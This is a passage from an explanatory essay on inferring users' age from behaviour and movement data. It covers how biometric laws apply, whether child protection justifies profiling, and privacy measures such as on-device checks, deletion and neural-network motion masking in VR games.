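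These laws differ over whether the data must identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a face measurement falls under the Illinois law only if it can identify the person. The table shows how the main laws would probably treat movement data used only to estimate age.

| Law | Biometric data covered | Movement used only to estimate age |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Data used to identify a person uniquely | Probably outside, though other GDPR rules apply |
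| EU AI Act | Physical or behavioural characteristics used to put people in categories | Probably inside |
| COPPA rule | Identifiers that can be used to recognise a child under 13 | Probably inside |
| Illinois biometric law | Listed identifiers, including hand and face geometry | Probably outside |
| Washington health privacy law | Includes identifying gait patterns | Possibly inside |

The legal result for a photograph of the hand would be different in Illinois, because hand geometry is on the state's list of biometric identifiers. The company could still argue that its software cannot identify anyone from the image.

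### Is child protection reason enough?

One argument for classifying people without consent is that the people the check is meant to catch would refuse it. A child pretending to be an adult would decline, and so would an adult pretending to be a child, so a system that needs their permission cannot stop them. The possible harm to a child who meets a predatory adult is also severe, whereas most adults lose little when software records that their account has existed for 11 years. Society already accepts some classification without consent, as when a bartender judges by sight whether to ask a customer for identification.

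The comparison with the bartender is limited because the bartender looks once, in the customer's presence, and keeps no record. Inference from behaviour can go on for years without the user knowing, and the company keeps the data. It also covers every user, including the children it is meant to protect. If a fifth of users are minors, the service profiles four adults for every child.

Lueks and colleagues argue that this makes surveillance seem normal. Their argument is strongest when a company would not otherwise have the data. If Discord already knows when each account was opened, using that date to spare the owner a document check adds little intrusion, but recording eye movements or keeping chat logs for longer for the same purpose adds a lot.

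Inference can reduce the amount of sensitive data in circulation by sparing some adults from uploading documents that could leak. In the 2025 incident at Discord's customer service contractor, attackers obtained identity documents, selfies and other information belonging to roughly 70,000 users, according to EFF. Inference may well be more private than checking everyone's documents, but it is not more private than giving children's settings to everyone who has not asked for more.

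The justification also depends on how well the method protects children. Ofcom's guidance did not list age inference among the methods capable of being highly effective. If behaviour cannot distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, profiling both gives little protection at an age limit of 16. Profiling can be more useful for finding a ten-year-old on an adult's account.

Protecting children is a good reason to infer age when a feature exposes them to adult strangers, the service already holds the data, and no less intrusive method works about as well. It does not justify profiling pupils or surgeons whose age or status is already on record.

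### How to make the intrusion smaller

Processing data on the user's own device removes the risk that a company will leak recordings, because the company never receives them. Lueks and colleagues describe two ways to do this for age checks. In one, the device estimates the user's age, stores the result and sends it to each service that requests it. In the other, a trusted organisation checks the user's age once and issues a digital credential, which the device uses to prove that the user is old enough. About half of the Australian adults surveyed were comfortable with digital codes of this kind, three times as many as were comfortable with activity tracking.

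Users still have to trust whoever makes the software. EFF points out that platforms' code is closed, audits are limited and users can see little of how the safeguards work. Processing on the device also suits some signals better than others. A headset can analyse hand movements locally, but an account history is normally stored on the company's servers.

Whatever the method, the service needs only an age band, such as "over 18", not a date of birth. But if it receives an exact answer every day, the day the band changes from "under 18" to "over 18" reveals the user's date of birth. Checking less often, or delaying the change by a random number of days, would make that date less certain.

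Deletion limits what a thief or a later owner of the company can find. Once a service no longer needs the data, it should delete its estimate of the user's age or role as well as the face image or recording. Data already used to train a model is harder to remove, because deleting the recording does not undo the training. A user who wants to contest an error may need the evidence, so a service could keep it until the appeal deadline and then delete it.

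Limits on reuse matter most for data that the service has to keep. A company can separate the age system from advertising, bar staff from using the system's data for anything else and let an outside auditor check that it does so. If it later wants to use the data for another purpose, it should ask users again. These limits are promises, so they depend on penalties for breaking them.

Motion masking protects data that a device has to send. *Deep Motion Masking*, mentioned earlier, describes how Nair and colleagues disguise movement in a multiplayer game. They trained four neural networks:

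1. One learns to recognise what a player is doing, whoever the player is.
2. Another learns to recognise the player, whatever they are doing.
3. A third changes the movement, using a set of random numbers, so that the action looks the same to the first network but the player looks different to the second.
4. The last one smooths out the jitter that this adds.

The random numbers used to mask a player's movements stay the same during a session and change for the next, so other players see a consistent person but cannot link that person to earlier sessions. In a test with 1,000 players, three programs identified players correctly 90% to 97% of the time from their original movements and less than 4% of the time from the masked ones. Masking added less than a millisecond of delay and changed game scores by 0.7% on average.

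An older method mainly disguised body measurements such as height and arm span. The best identification program still recognised 96% of players by the way they turned their hands. In a separate test with 500 players and more than three hours of training data for each, a single number describing the left hand's rotation was enough to identify the player in 84% of the 30-second recordings.

Nair and colleagues trained the system on only one game, where it shifted the sword's point of contact with a block by about 6.5 centimetres on average. They advise against using it where precision matters, such as in telemedicine, so it would not suit a surgical simulator.

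Masking users' movements also interferes with age checks. Nair and colleagues argue that hiding a player's identity requires hiding personal characteristics that could reveal it, although they did not test age. If masking removed every trace of age, a check that used only masked movement could do no better than give every user the same chance of being an adult, which would be 80% if a fifth of users were minors. If some traces remained, the check might still work but make more mistakes. Few researchers have measured this. Of the 50 studies of defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 42 cover preventing users from being recognised, and only six cover preventing characteristics such as age or gender from being inferred.

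A headset could avoid the conflict by estimating age from the original movements, then sending the game only an age band and the masked movements. The game company would have to trust the headset's estimate, and the headset maker would still have access to the original data. A company that did not trust the estimate could detect players who mask their movements and restrict them as if they had refused the check. People can hardly tell masked movement from real movement, but Nair and colleagues found that software can do so almost every time.
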